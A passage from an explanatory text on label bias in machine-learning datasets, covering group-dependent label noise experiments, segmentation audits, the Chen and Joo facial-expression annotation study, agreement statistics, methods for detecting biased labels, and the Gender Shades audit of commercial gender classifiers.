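Unequal noise also affects which model a developer chooses, because each additional real error in B adds only 0.4 to the count of measured errors. Suppose the groups are the same size and a second model errs on 16% of A and 26% of B. It makes more real errors overall than the first (21% against 20%), but its measured error is lower (28.2% against 29%), so the developer would choose it even though it is worse for B.

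Adding a fairness constraint can make a model less accurate for every group when some of its training labels are wrong. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) used Adult, a US census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random and left the men's unchanged. A classifier trained only for accuracy was right about 91.6% of women and 80.4% of men. When they also required equal true positive rates for the two groups, accuracy fell to 88.3% for women and 73.0% for men. Men lost more accuracy even though their labels were correct.

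This happens because some of the women labeled positive are actually negative. A good model rejects them, so it appears to miss more positives among women than among men. Accepting nearly everyone closes that apparent gap. In the experiment, the false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%.

### Mislabelling a group or leaving it out

Blum and Stangl also consider what happens when true positives from B are missing from the data instead of mislabelled. In the example above, more than three quarters of them would have to be missing before the classifier rejected everyone in B, while mislabelling 37.5% of them is enough. Mislabelling does more damage because it adds a negative as well as removing a positive. If positives and negatives go missing at the same rate, their balance doesn't change, and the classifier still learns the best rule as long as enough examples remain.

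Ceccon and colleagues compared the two problems on seven real datasets, of which five were tables of records and two were collections of medical images. In one set of experiments, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training and validation data. In another, they kept the group but changed 20%, 80% or all of its positive labels to negative. They did not change the test data, and they repeated each experiment ten times.

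The table gives the average difference in true positive rate between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points. Equal opportunity requires a difference of zero. The results are for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images.

| Dataset and groups | Unaltered | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
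|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult (income), married and unmarried | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Compas (reoffending), White and Black | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime (local crime rates), White and other | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables (employment), White and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German (credit risk), over 25 and younger | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
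| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), lighter and darker skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, both between men and women, and narrowed it for unmarried people in Adult. Flipping a fifth of the group's positive labels widened the gap significantly in four comparisons, and flipping all of them did so in six. Few annotators would mislabel every positive, so the 20% column is more realistic. Even there, the true positive rate for women in Adult fell from 53% to 40%, while the rate for men stayed at 61%.

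A model can predict well for a group without training on that group's data if the rule it learns from everyone else also fits the group. This seems roughly true of most of these datasets, but it may not be true of others. None of the seven is a face dataset, so the results don't show how much composition bias matters in gender classification.

Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two problems. When a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positives had the wrong label, leaving the group out of training altogether gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight comparisons, but most of these differences were smaller than the variation between repeats. The clearest difference, 13 points, was for unmarried people in the Adult dataset. They warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion, and suggest reserving scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing.

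The unaltered labels may have contained errors. For the chest X-rays, software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding bias to labels that may already have been biased.

### When a model can tell the groups apart

In the Compas data, a positive label means that a defendant did not reoffend. Flipping every positive label for Black defendants slightly narrowed the gap with White defendants but made the model worse for both groups. The true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for White defendants, even though the White defendants' labels were correct.

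Ceccon and colleagues attribute this to how well the other information in a dataset reveals a person's group. They trained a second model to predict the group and scored it on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The scores were about 0.69 for Compas and 0.68 for Folktables, but 0.93 for sex in Adult and nearly 1 for sex in the chest X-rays. A model that can't distinguish the groups learns one rule from the mixture of good and bad labels, but a model that can may learn a separate, harsher rule for the mislabelled group. When the researchers removed the features that best revealed sex from Adult, flipping labels widened the gap less.

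*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) derives the same pattern mathematically for underdiagnosis, where some sick patients in one group are labeled healthy. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment that changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative in several medical image datasets. It compared ten models trained on the altered labels with ten trained on the original ones.

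Performance did not fall significantly where the groups were hard to tell apart (a score below 0.9). The mislabelled images were a small part of the data, and the models could learn the correct pattern from the other group. As the groups became easier to tell apart, performance fell more for the mislabelled group and was mostly unaffected for the other. Together with the Compas result, this suggests that when a model can't separate the groups, a small labelling bias may do little harm, but a large one will harm performance for every group.

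Some of the damage can come from the last step of development, when the developer uses validation data to choose the cut-off score above which a case counts as positive. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tested models that classify breast density in mammograms, after adding label errors for images from one manufacturer's machines. When those images were the majority and the training labels were biased, their true positive rate was 89.8% with correct validation labels, but 51.8% with validation labels that had the same bias. The network had evidently still learned to rank the images well, but the biased validation labels led to the wrong cut-off.

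### Outlines drawn by experts and by machines

In image segmentation, a model marks the area of something, such as a tumour, instead of giving the whole image one label. Drawing outlines by hand is slow, so many datasets include outlines drawn by software. Researchers score a model by how much the area it marks overlaps with the reference label. One common measure, the Dice score, is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

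In a 2026 study of label bias in segmentation, Parikh and colleagues shrank the outlines on some of the women's images in a collection of 30,000 face photographs. They then scored the trained models against both the altered and the original outlines, using a related measure that divides the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline by the total area the two cover.

| Women's outlines shrunk | Gap between men and women on altered outlines | Gap on original outlines |
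|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

Someone with only the altered outlines would have overestimated the gap at first, and then thought it was shrinking when it had tripled. The jump between 50% and 75% fits the flip model, because once most outlines are too small, the most common label for a pixel near the edge changes and the model learns to leave that pixel out.

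The altered labels also led the network to represent men's and women's images more differently. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from 0% to 100%, the distance between the two groups' average internal representations grew from 7.5 to 19.0. A model may therefore become better at separating groups because their labels differ.

Machine-drawn outlines can distort an audit even when a model performs equally well for all groups. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) studied a collection of neck MRI scans. Experts had outlined the bones and discs in about 40% of the scans, and a model trained on those outlines had outlined the rest. The researchers trained a new model on both kinds of outlines and tested it on 76 scans with expert outlines. They scored its predictions twice, once against the expert outlines and once against outlines from a second model trained only on expert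 outlines.

The first model's average Dice score was 0.897 against the experts' outlines and 0.973 against the second model's. The two models were trained on many of the same expert outlines and tended to make the same mistakes, so comparing the first with the second made it look more accurate than it was. With the expert outlines as the reference, none of 63 statistical tests showed a significant difference by sex, race or age. With the machine outlines, 11 did, all for age.

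The difference between age groups was smaller on the machine outlines, at 0.6 points against 2.7. But the scores within each group also varied about a quarter as much, so the tests could detect the smaller difference. Juni and colleagues conclude that the model is fair by standard measures. The audit used 76 scans, about 20 of them from Black patients, so it could have missed a modest racial difference.

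Better labels do not always close a gap in accuracy between groups. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used breast MRI scans from 1,506 cancer patients. Each scan had one tumour outline from an expert and one from software, and the software's outlines were less accurate for younger women. They trained models on equal numbers of patients from three age groups. The table gives the difference in average Dice score between patients aged 55 and over and those aged 40 and under.

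| Training outlines | Test outlines | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.040 |
| Expert | Software | 0.056 |
| Software | Expert | 0.066 |

Testing on the software's outlines exaggerated the gap between age groups by 40%, and training on them widened the real gap by 66%. But a gap of 0.040 remained when experts had drawn every outline, so the software's errors can't fully explain it. Giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases reduced the gap only to 0.036.

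In another experiment, the team replaced some of the experts' outlines with the software's, for either the youngest or the oldest group, and concluded that label quality was not the main cause. The test was weak because it replaced only outlines on which the software already agreed closely with the experts. The gap also rose to 0.057 when the team replaced outlines for older patients, which doesn't fit well with the claim that nothing changed.

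The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the tumours themselves, which were on average 66% larger in the youngest group than in the oldest and varied more in size. Dense breast tissue, which is more common in younger women, can also hide a tumour's edge from radiologists, so even the expert outlines may be less accurate for these patients. The study had nothing more reliable, such as surgical measurements, to check them against.

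## Testing a labelled dataset for systematic bias

If annotators call more women than men happy in a set of photographs, they may be biased, or the women may be smiling more. A test for annotator bias therefore has to compare cases that are alike apart from the group. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference, such as a record, a measurement or an expert's judgement, that shows which cases are alike.
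2. Among those cases, compare how often annotators gave each label to each group.
3. Check whether the reference itself makes more errors, or different ones, for one of the groups.
4. Train a model on the labels and see whether it reproduces the difference.

In their 2021 study of facial expressions, Chen and Joo carried out all four steps.

### "Happy" labels and facial muscles

Chen and Joo's reference was the pair of cheek and lip movements, called action units, that define a happy expression. They write their condition for unbiased labels as Y ⊥ Z | AU, meaning that the label Y is independent of gender Z once the action units AU are fixed. The condition resembles equalized odds, but it applies to the labels instead of a model's predictions and fixes the movements instead of the true outcome.

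Experts had coded the muscle movements in hardly any of the photographs, so Chen and Joo used OpenFace, a program that estimates the strength of each movement. They checked it on 24,600 expert-coded images from another collection, EmotioNet. OpenFace and the experts had different cut-offs for when a movement counts as present, so Chen and Joo chose the cut-offs that best matched the experts overall. With those cut-offs, OpenFace was about equally accurate for men and women on both smile movements.

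The same check failed for anger. One of the four movements that define an angry expression is a lowered brow, and OpenFace was right about it on 85.4% of men's faces and 92.8% of women's. Chen and Joo then set separate cut-offs for men and women, which equalised accuracy at about 86% by making the program worse on women. They could not check two of the other movements because EmotioNet had no expert coding for them.

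They then compared laboratory datasets, in which people pose expressions for a camera, with web datasets, in which annotators label photographs found online. The table gives the percentage of faces labelled "happy". A dash means there were too few faces to test.

| Dataset | Both movements, men | Both movements, women | Neither movement, men | Neither movement, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8 | 77.1 | – | – |
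| CFD (laboratory) | 88.4 | 89.0 | – | – |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1 | 87.0 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8 | 90.5 | 19.7 | 19.2 |
| AffectNet, human labels (web) | 77.8 | 86.0 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| AffectNet, network's labels (web) | 90.7 | 93.4 | 15.1 | 23.6 |

Every difference in the web collections was significant except the one for RAF-DB faces with neither movement, while none in the laboratory collections was. Chen and Joo suggest that experts vet laboratory photographs carefully, while untrained people label the web ones. The label in a posed collection may also largely follow from what the person was asked to show, which leaves annotators little to judge. The laboratory collections are also small, with 980 and 1,207 photographs. In KDEF, a gap of nearly 7 points in the opposite direction was not significant, so the test could have missed a bias as large as those in the web collections.

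The pattern was reversed for anger. Among AffectNet faces with a lowered brow, annotators labelled 28.7% of the men and 11.2% of the women as angry. Younger people were generally more likely than older people to be labelled "happy", and there was no consistent pattern by race. These last two results are less certain because most of the collections contain few older people and few non-White people.

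### Other explanations for the gap

Chen and Joo argue that because OpenFace is equally accurate for men and women, any remaining gap must come from the annotators. This doesn't follow if women smile more often in the photographs. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men are smiling. For both sexes, a detector correctly classifies 90% of the smiling faces and 90% of the others. The annotators make no mistakes, labelling all the smiling faces happy and no others.

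| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces that the detector counts as smiling | 450 | 270 |
| Other faces that the detector counts as smiling | 50 | 70 |
| "Happy" labels among faces it counts as smiling | 90% (450 of 500) | 79% (270 of 340) |
| "Happy" labels among the remaining faces | 10% (50 of 500) | 5% (30 of 660) |

The labels are perfect, but they fail the test by 11 points in one row and 5 in the other. Fewer men smile, so the detector's false alarms make up a larger share of the men it counts as smiling. Most of the web collections show the same pattern, with more "happy" labels for women whether or not the detector found a smile. In KDEF, each person posed the same set of expressions, so men and women smiled equally often and this problem would not arise. The difference between laboratory and web collections could therefore come from biased labels or from the detector's errors.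 An auditor could find out which by having experts code the facial movements in a sample of the photographs being tested.

A related problem is that a faint smile and a broad grin both count as "movement present". Women smile more than men, and there is evidence that they exaggerate positive expressions, according to a Scientific American description of research by McDuff and colleagues. Chen and Joo partly addressed this by repeating the comparison with the estimated strength of each movement. Gender still predicted the "happy" label in all the web data, although the estimates came from the same imperfect program.

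A conditional test assumes that the reference captures everything relevant to the label. Defining happiness by two muscle movements may not satisfy this assumption, because annotators can also see a person's posture and surroundings. If more of the women's photographs than the men's were taken at parties, for instance, a careful annotator would have good reason to call more of the women happy, and the test would count this as bias.

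ExpW and AffectNet had no gender labels, so Chen and Joo assigned them with a classifier that was 94.5% accurate on its own test data. If its errors were unrelated to expression, they would mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller. But Hess, Adams and colleagues (2009), in *Face Gender and Emotion Expression*, found that people are more likely to take an androgynous face for a woman's when it looks happy. A classifier trained on human judgements of gender could learn the same bias and label some happy-looking men as women, which would inflate the gap. RAF-DB has its own gender labels and shows the largest gap for faces with both movements, so the classifier's errors can't fully explain the gap. However, if people assigned RAF-DB's gender labels from the photographs, those labels may have the same bias.

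### Whether the bias reaches a model

To test the effect on a model, Chen and Joo changed some of ExpW's labels. For each combination of movements, they calculated the average share of "happy" labels. They then relabelled randomly chosen men from "unhappy" to "happy" and women from "happy" to "unhappy" until both sexes had that share. This makes some labels wrong but removes the difference between the sexes.

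One neural network was trained on the original labels and another on the altered ones, and both were tested on faces from the Chicago Face Database (CFD). In the test set, 36.29% of the faces of each sex were happy.

| Training labels | Women predicted happy | Men predicted happy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.16% | 33.42% | 0.057 |
| Altered | 36.55% | 36.03% | 0.005 |

The first row is useful evidence because the test labels did not come from OpenFace. The network classified more women than men as happy, although equal proportions of each were happy. It could have learned this from biased training labels, or from training images in which women really do smile more.

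The second row does not fully separate these causes. Chen and Joo trained the second network on a subset with 3,000 images for each combination of movements and gender, but describe no such balancing for the first. Balancing alone could have closed part of the gap. A cleaner experiment would train both networks on the same images and change only the labels.

Chen and Joo considered altering labels undesirable, partly because it could have legal implications, so they developed a training method that leaves them alone. It repeatedly takes three images: X₁ and X₂, which show the same movements, and X₃, which shows different ones. If f(X) is the network's internal representation of an image, the method adds a penalty of

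max(0, ‖f(X₁) − f(X₂)‖² − ‖f(X₁) − f(X₃)‖² + α).

The penalty is zero when the matching pair is closer than the mismatched pair by at least the margin α. The network minimises its ordinary classification error plus λ times this penalty, where λ controls how far it may depart from the given labels. The network learns similar representations for a man and a woman with the same smile, which makes it harder to classify them differently.

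Chen and Joo compared this method with four others, many of them based on techniques for composition bias. They trained each model five times. The table gives the average gap between men and women on CFD, followed by the variation between runs. The smaller network was trained on 8,000 images and the larger one on 20,000.

| Method | Happiness, larger network | Happiness, smaller network | Anger, larger network |
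|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.059 ± 0.035 | 0.079 ± 0.009 | 0.064 ± 0.020 |
| Uniform confusion | 0.046 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.021 | 0.044 ± 0.025 |
| Gradient projection | 0.036 ± 0.014 | 0.070 ± 0.036 | 0.031 ± 0.031 |
| Domain discriminative training | 0.076 ± 0.024 | 0.064 ± 0.029 | 0.041 ± 0.051 |
| Domain independent training | 0.029 ± 0.015 | 0.062 ± 0.035 | 0.021 ± 0.018 |
| Chen and Joo's method | 0.006 ± 0.020 | 0.028 ± 0.029 | 0.018 ± 0.039 |

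Their method had the smallest average gap each time. For anger, though, its lead over domain independent training was only 0.003, far less than the variation between runs. The comparison also measures only the gap, which a model can narrow by performing worse for everyone. The method relies on OpenFace to determine which faces match, so any errors in OpenFace carry over.

### Agreement between annotators

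Many dataset creators report how often annotators agreed instead of checking labels against a reference. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is how often two annotators would agree by chance, given how often each one uses each label. In an example from Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, two people agree on 70 of 100 items when chance alone would give 54. Kappa is therefore 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35.

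Kappa measures agreement between annotators, so it can't detect a bias they share. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts from each of two groups, A and B, and 40 posts in each group are actually abusive. Each annotator makes 20 errors. In the first case, both wrongly label the same 20 harmless posts from group B as abusive. In the second, each annotator's errors are spread evenly over both groups and both labels, and the two never mislabel the same post. Kappa is 1 in the first case and about 0.58 in the second, although only the first set of labels is biased against group B.

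| | Shared bias | Separate random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's errors in group A | 0 | 10 |
| Each annotator's errors in group B | 20 | 10 |
| Posts on which they agree | 200 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.58 |

A developer who required a kappa of at least 0.8 would accept the biased labels and reject the others. Yet every label the annotators agree on in the rejected set is correct, and a third person could settle the other 40. The biased set has no disagreements to prompt a second look.

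Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who measure students' engagement by raised hands. They can agree almost perfectly while missing every student who is engaged but quiet.

Recruiting both men and women as annotators may not remove a shared bias about gender. The University of Essex's *women perceived happier and men angrier despite actual emotions* (2022) summarises a study led by Sebastian Korb in which men and women made the same mistakes. Both were more likely to judge happy faces and voices as female and angry ones as male.

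Low agreement isn't proof of bias either. As *WordNet-feelings* (2018) points out, kappa does not show whether disagreements are random or follow a pattern. More detailed statistical models can separate some of the causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's tendencies and temporary circumstances such as fatigue. But if all the annotators misjudged one group in the same way, their bias could appear in such a model as item difficulty.

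Comparing two sets of labels has the same weakness. For *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, a 2019 study of pedestrian detection, crowdworkers classified 22% of the people in the training images as darker-skinned, and the researchers themselves classified 20.5% of the people in a separate set of images that way. The researchers acknowledge that the similar percentages can't rule out a bias shared by both groups. Because the images were different, the percentages also can't show whether the two groups would have agreed about any particular person.

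### Blind relabelling and matched pairs

When no record or measurement is available, experts can relabel a sample without seeing the original labels and, if possible, without knowing which group each case concerns. The sample should include cases on which the first annotators agreed, because a bias they shared would not show up as disagreement. WordNet-feelings also relabelled cases of agreement, but to catch agreement by chance. It relabelled every word sense that both annotators had called "not a feeling", because chance agreement was especially likely for that answer.

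Hiding the group can also remove information that the experts need. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, had 13 people judge 15 pairs of papers as a check. Each pair had one paper written by humans and one by a language model, and the judges weren't told which was which. To hide the source, the researchers removed figures, appendices and references, which they note may have made some papers seem incomplete, especially the human ones. The pairs were also those on which the automated reviewers had most favoured the language model's paper, so the results can't be applied to all the papers.

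For some tasks, hiding the demographic group from annotators makes their labels worse. Removing every sign of gender from a face may also remove much of its expression, and annotators may need to know a tweet's dialect to understand it.

Showing annotators some items twice is also useful, because it measures whether a person's judgements change over a long job. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of phrasing in research papers, showed each annotator 40 items from every batch a second time under new identifiers. Repeated items would not reveal a steady bias, because an annotator who always misreads a dialect would give the same wrong answer twice.

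Matched pairs test the annotators more directly. A researcher prepares two versions of each case that differ only in a cue to the group, such as the name on a message or the hairstyle on an otherwise identical face. The researcher randomly assigns each annotator one version of a case, so that nobody notices the comparison. Sap and colleagues used a related design when they told some crowdworkers a tweet's dialect.

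The analysis uses the pairs whose two versions received different labels. Suppose annotators label 500 pairs of messages, one label per version. In 60 pairs, they call only the version with a Black-associated name offensive, and in 30 pairs, only the version with a White-associated name. Without bias, the 90 mismatched pairs should split about evenly. The difference of 30 is about 3.2 times its standard error (the square root of 90), so chance is unlikely to explain it. The Black-associated name raises the rate of offensive labels by an estimated 6 percentage points (30 of 500). The test works without reference labels because the correct label should be the same for both versions.

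This depends on changing only the intended cue, which is difficult with faces. Men and women differ on average in features such as the eyebrows and forehead, and these can make a face look more dominant or more friendly. *The adaptive value associated with expressing and perceiving angry-male and happy-female faces*, a review, describes studies in which the usual differences between the sexes disappeared when the faces had equal physical signs of dominance. The review leaves open whether the effect comes more from the face or from the viewer. *Facial appearance, gender, and emotion expression* (2004) treats signs of dominance and friendliness as confounded with gender, and its participants even rated women as angrier and men as happier.

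Two images of a face that differ only in hairstyle measure the effect of believing that someone is a woman, while photographs of real men and women also include the effect of face shape. In *Do We Expect Women to Look Happier Than They Are?*, Steephen, Mehta and Bapi (2018) start from the view that feminine features make a woman look happier than a man with an equally strong smile. If that explains the difference in labels, the labels still fail Chen and Joo's condition, but warning annotators about stereotypes may do little to correct them.

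Researchers can also run this kind of matched-pair test on a finished model. Chen and Joo cite Denton and colleagues, who tested a smile classifier trained on CelebA. The classifier was more likely to predict a smile after they digitally removed a person's beard or added make-up, with everything else the same. Testing a model this way can't identify the source of its bias, though, whereas testing annotators measures their judgement before any model is trained.

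### Using a model to find wrong labels

Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning, a recent method for finding suspect labels automatically, to outlines in images. They divide the images into five parts and predict the outlines in each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model predicts an outline it was trained on. The method flags a pixel when the model's predicted label differs from the annotator's and the model's confidence is at least as high as it usually is for pixels that annotators gave the predicted label. An auditor then compares the share of flagged pixels between groups and checks whether the annotators' outlines tend to be too large or too small.

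In the face photographs, the flagged share for women rose from 3.1% when none of their outlines were artificially shrunk to 9.3% when a quarter were and 15.0% when half were, while the share for men stayed at about 3%. The method also correctly indicated that the outlines were too small. When all the women's outlines were shrunk, both signals weakened because the model had learned to draw small outlines for women, so its outlines no longer differed from the labels.

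The method therefore assumes that the model can still learn the right pattern from the data, and that the groups are about equally hard to label. The second assumption may fail on real images. In a collection of skin lesion photographs, the flagged share was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. Annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, or the model may have had more trouble finding the edges. Parikh and colleagues therefore treat the flags as signs of possible bias rather than measurements of it.

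Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, start from a model's mistakes on test data and estimate which training examples contributed to them. The influence of training example j on test example k is approximately

−∇L(k) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(j),

where L is the model's loss (a measure of its error), ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the model's parameters change, and H describes how the average training loss curves. A positive score means that giving the training example more weight would increase the error on the test example. Training examples with high scores across many mistakes are suspects.

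The researchers relabelled 20% of the nines as fours in a set of images of handwritten fours and nines. With a suitable threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. On chest X-rays with 20% of the positive labels flipped, the wrong labels also tended to have higher scores. These flips were random within one class, so the experiments did not test bias against a demographic group. The method also relies on correct test labels. If the test set had the same bias as the training set, the model's correct predictions for the mislabelled group could count as mistakes, and the method could flag the accurate training labels that led to them.

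Any method that works only from the biased labels faces the more basic problem that different combinations of true rates and annotator bias can produce the same share of positive labels. If 30% of a group's labels are positive, the annotators may have been fair and 30% of its members may be truly positive. Or 50% may be truly positive, with annotators having recorded 40% of those members as negative. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in *ProbLog4Fairness*, a method for training models on biased data. When a program tries to learn the bias rates and the classifier together, more than one combination fits the data equally well, and some of those classifiers may be biased. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore set the bias rates from outside knowledge or estimate them from a small part of the data that has both biased and unbiased labels.

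## The Gender Shades audit and its repeats

Researchers who have a dataset's labels can test them for bias, but people outside a company usually have only its product, which they can test by submitting inputs and recording the outputs. Buolamwini and Gebru audited three commercial gender classification services this way in spring 2017 and published the results in February 2018.

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, was working on an art installation that tracked people's head movements with commercial face software. MIT News reports that apparent bias in the tracking prompted the Gender Shades research. In her written testimony to the US Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019), Buolamwini recalls that face software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Detecting a face is a separate task from classifying its gender, which is easier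 to score because there are only two possible answers.

### From two skewed benchmarks to a new one

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked whether existing benchmarks could reveal differences between groups. They chose IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015 as a geographically diverse collection of public figures, and Adience, a 2014 benchmark made for classifying gender and age. One of the two researchers assigned each person a Fitzpatrick skin type from one image. They counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

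The table compares the two collections with the one that Buolamwini and Gebru then built, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

| Benchmark | People | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

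IJB-A contained only 22 darker-skinned women, so even misclassifying all of them would barely lower a system's overall accuracy.

For the new benchmark, the researchers used parliamentarians' official portraits, which were available on government websites under permissive licences. They picked countries from a ranking of parliaments by the share of seats held by women. Rwanda ranked first, Senegal and South Africa were the next-highest African countries, and three Nordic countries were in the top ten.

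| Parliament | People | Women | Darker-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 437 | 41.4% | 79.2% |
| Senegal | 149 | 43.0% | 100% |
| Rwanda | 75 | 60.0% | 100% |
| Sweden | 349 | 46.7% | 4.9% |
| Finland | 197 | 42.6% | 1.0% |
| Iceland | 63 | 47.6% | 0% |

Buolamwini and Gebru classified people by skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries, and people in the same category can have very different skin. Cameras are also often set up to expose lighter skin well, so skin type could affect the image. Three annotators, including both researchers, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist assigned the final skin types. The researchers grouped the six types into two partly because a skin type judged from a photograph can easily be off by one.

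Choosing countries at opposite ends of the skin-type scale made the two groups distinct, but it also meant that skin type correlated with geography. Of the 589 darker-skinned people, 570 sat in African parliaments. Of the 681 lighter-skinned people, 590 sat in Nordic parliaments and the other 91 were South African. Any difference between African and Nordic portraits, such as lighting or resolution, could therefore look like an effect of skin type.

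### Error rates in the four subgroups

The services came from Microsoft and IBM, which had large shares of the market, and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru added Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to work better on their own populations. Google offered no public gender classifier at the time. None of the three companies reported accuracy on an existing gender benchmark in its documentation.

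The table gives the share of people whom each service assigned to the wrong gender.

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The benchmark contained about 271 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's service misclassified about 56 of them as men, Face++ about 93 and IBM's about 94. Among about 385 lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's service made no errors, Face++ made about three and IBM's made one. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the error rates of Face++ and IBM's service on darker-skinned women were closer to that of guessing than to their own error rates on lighter-skinned men.

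These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The audit included 271 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on the rates for that group is only about 5 or 6 percentage points. But the rates apply to official portraits, in which people face the camera and the lighting is fairly even. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

The table's 6.0% error rate for Face++ on lighter-skinned women appears to be a mistake. Combined with the 0.8% rate for lighter-skinned men, it would give an error rate of about 3% on lighter-skinned people overall, but the paper reports 4.7%. The paper's totals for women and for everyone are also higher than the 6.0% figure would produce. All three totals are consistent with a rate between 9% and 10%. This correction would narrow the Face++ gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women, but the gap would still be about 25 points.

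Results by gender alone or skin type alone would have hidden much of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. That rate was also higher than the separate gaps for gender and skin type would suggest. Compared with lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was 1.7 points higher for lighter-skinned women and 6.0 points higher for darker-skinned men. Adding these gaps gives an expected rate of only 7.7% for darker-skinned women. For IBM, the same calculation gives 18.8%, but the actual rate was 34.7%. Face++ was about equally accurate on darker- and lighter-skinned men, so an audit of men alone would have missed the effect of skin type.

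The mix of people in a benchmark can make the same service look much more accurate. If IBM's service had these four error rates on a collection with IJB-A's mix, its overall error rate would be 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

Of the three services, only IBM's reported a confidence score with each answer. Its scores were near 1 for lighter-skinned people of both sexes but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A developer using the service could have noticed the lower confidence for this group, while customers of the other two got just "female" or "male". None of the companies let customers adjust the cut-off between the two answers.

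### The South African portraits

Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits separately to find out whether image quality explained the gaps. These portraits had the most consistent pose and lighting of any parliament's in the benchmark and were similar in resolution to the European ones. South Africa's was also the only parliament with a substantial number of people in both skin groups.

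| Service | Darker-skinned women (about 154) | Darker-skinned men (about 192) | Lighter-skinned women (about 27) | Lighter-skinned men (about 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 36.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 33.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Every error that Microsoft's service made on these portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. The sample included only 27 lighter-skinned women, so zero errors among them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. Even so, the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women is too large to be due to sampling chance. Buolamwini and Gebru conclude that differences between the countries' images do not fully account for the results.

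The figures support that conclusion well for women. For men, they suggest that the country of the portrait mattered a good deal. Microsoft's service misclassified about 19 darker-skinned men in the whole benchmark and none from South Africa. All 19 must therefore be among the roughly 126 darker-skinned men from other countries, nearly all Senegalese or Rwandan, so the error rate for that group was 15%. IBM's error rate was about 22% for the same group and 5.7% for darker-skinned men from South Africa. The portraits from Senegal and Rwanda varied more in pose and lighting, which may explain the difference, though the men's faces and clothing may also have differed.

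Outside South Africa, Microsoft's service misclassified about 20 of 117 darker-skinned women, or 17%, slightly more than its 15% for men. The large gap between darker-skinned women and men in its full results therefore comes mostly from the South African portraits. The other two services had a clear gap between the sexes both in the South African portraits and in the rest.

### Two swapped columns in the results table

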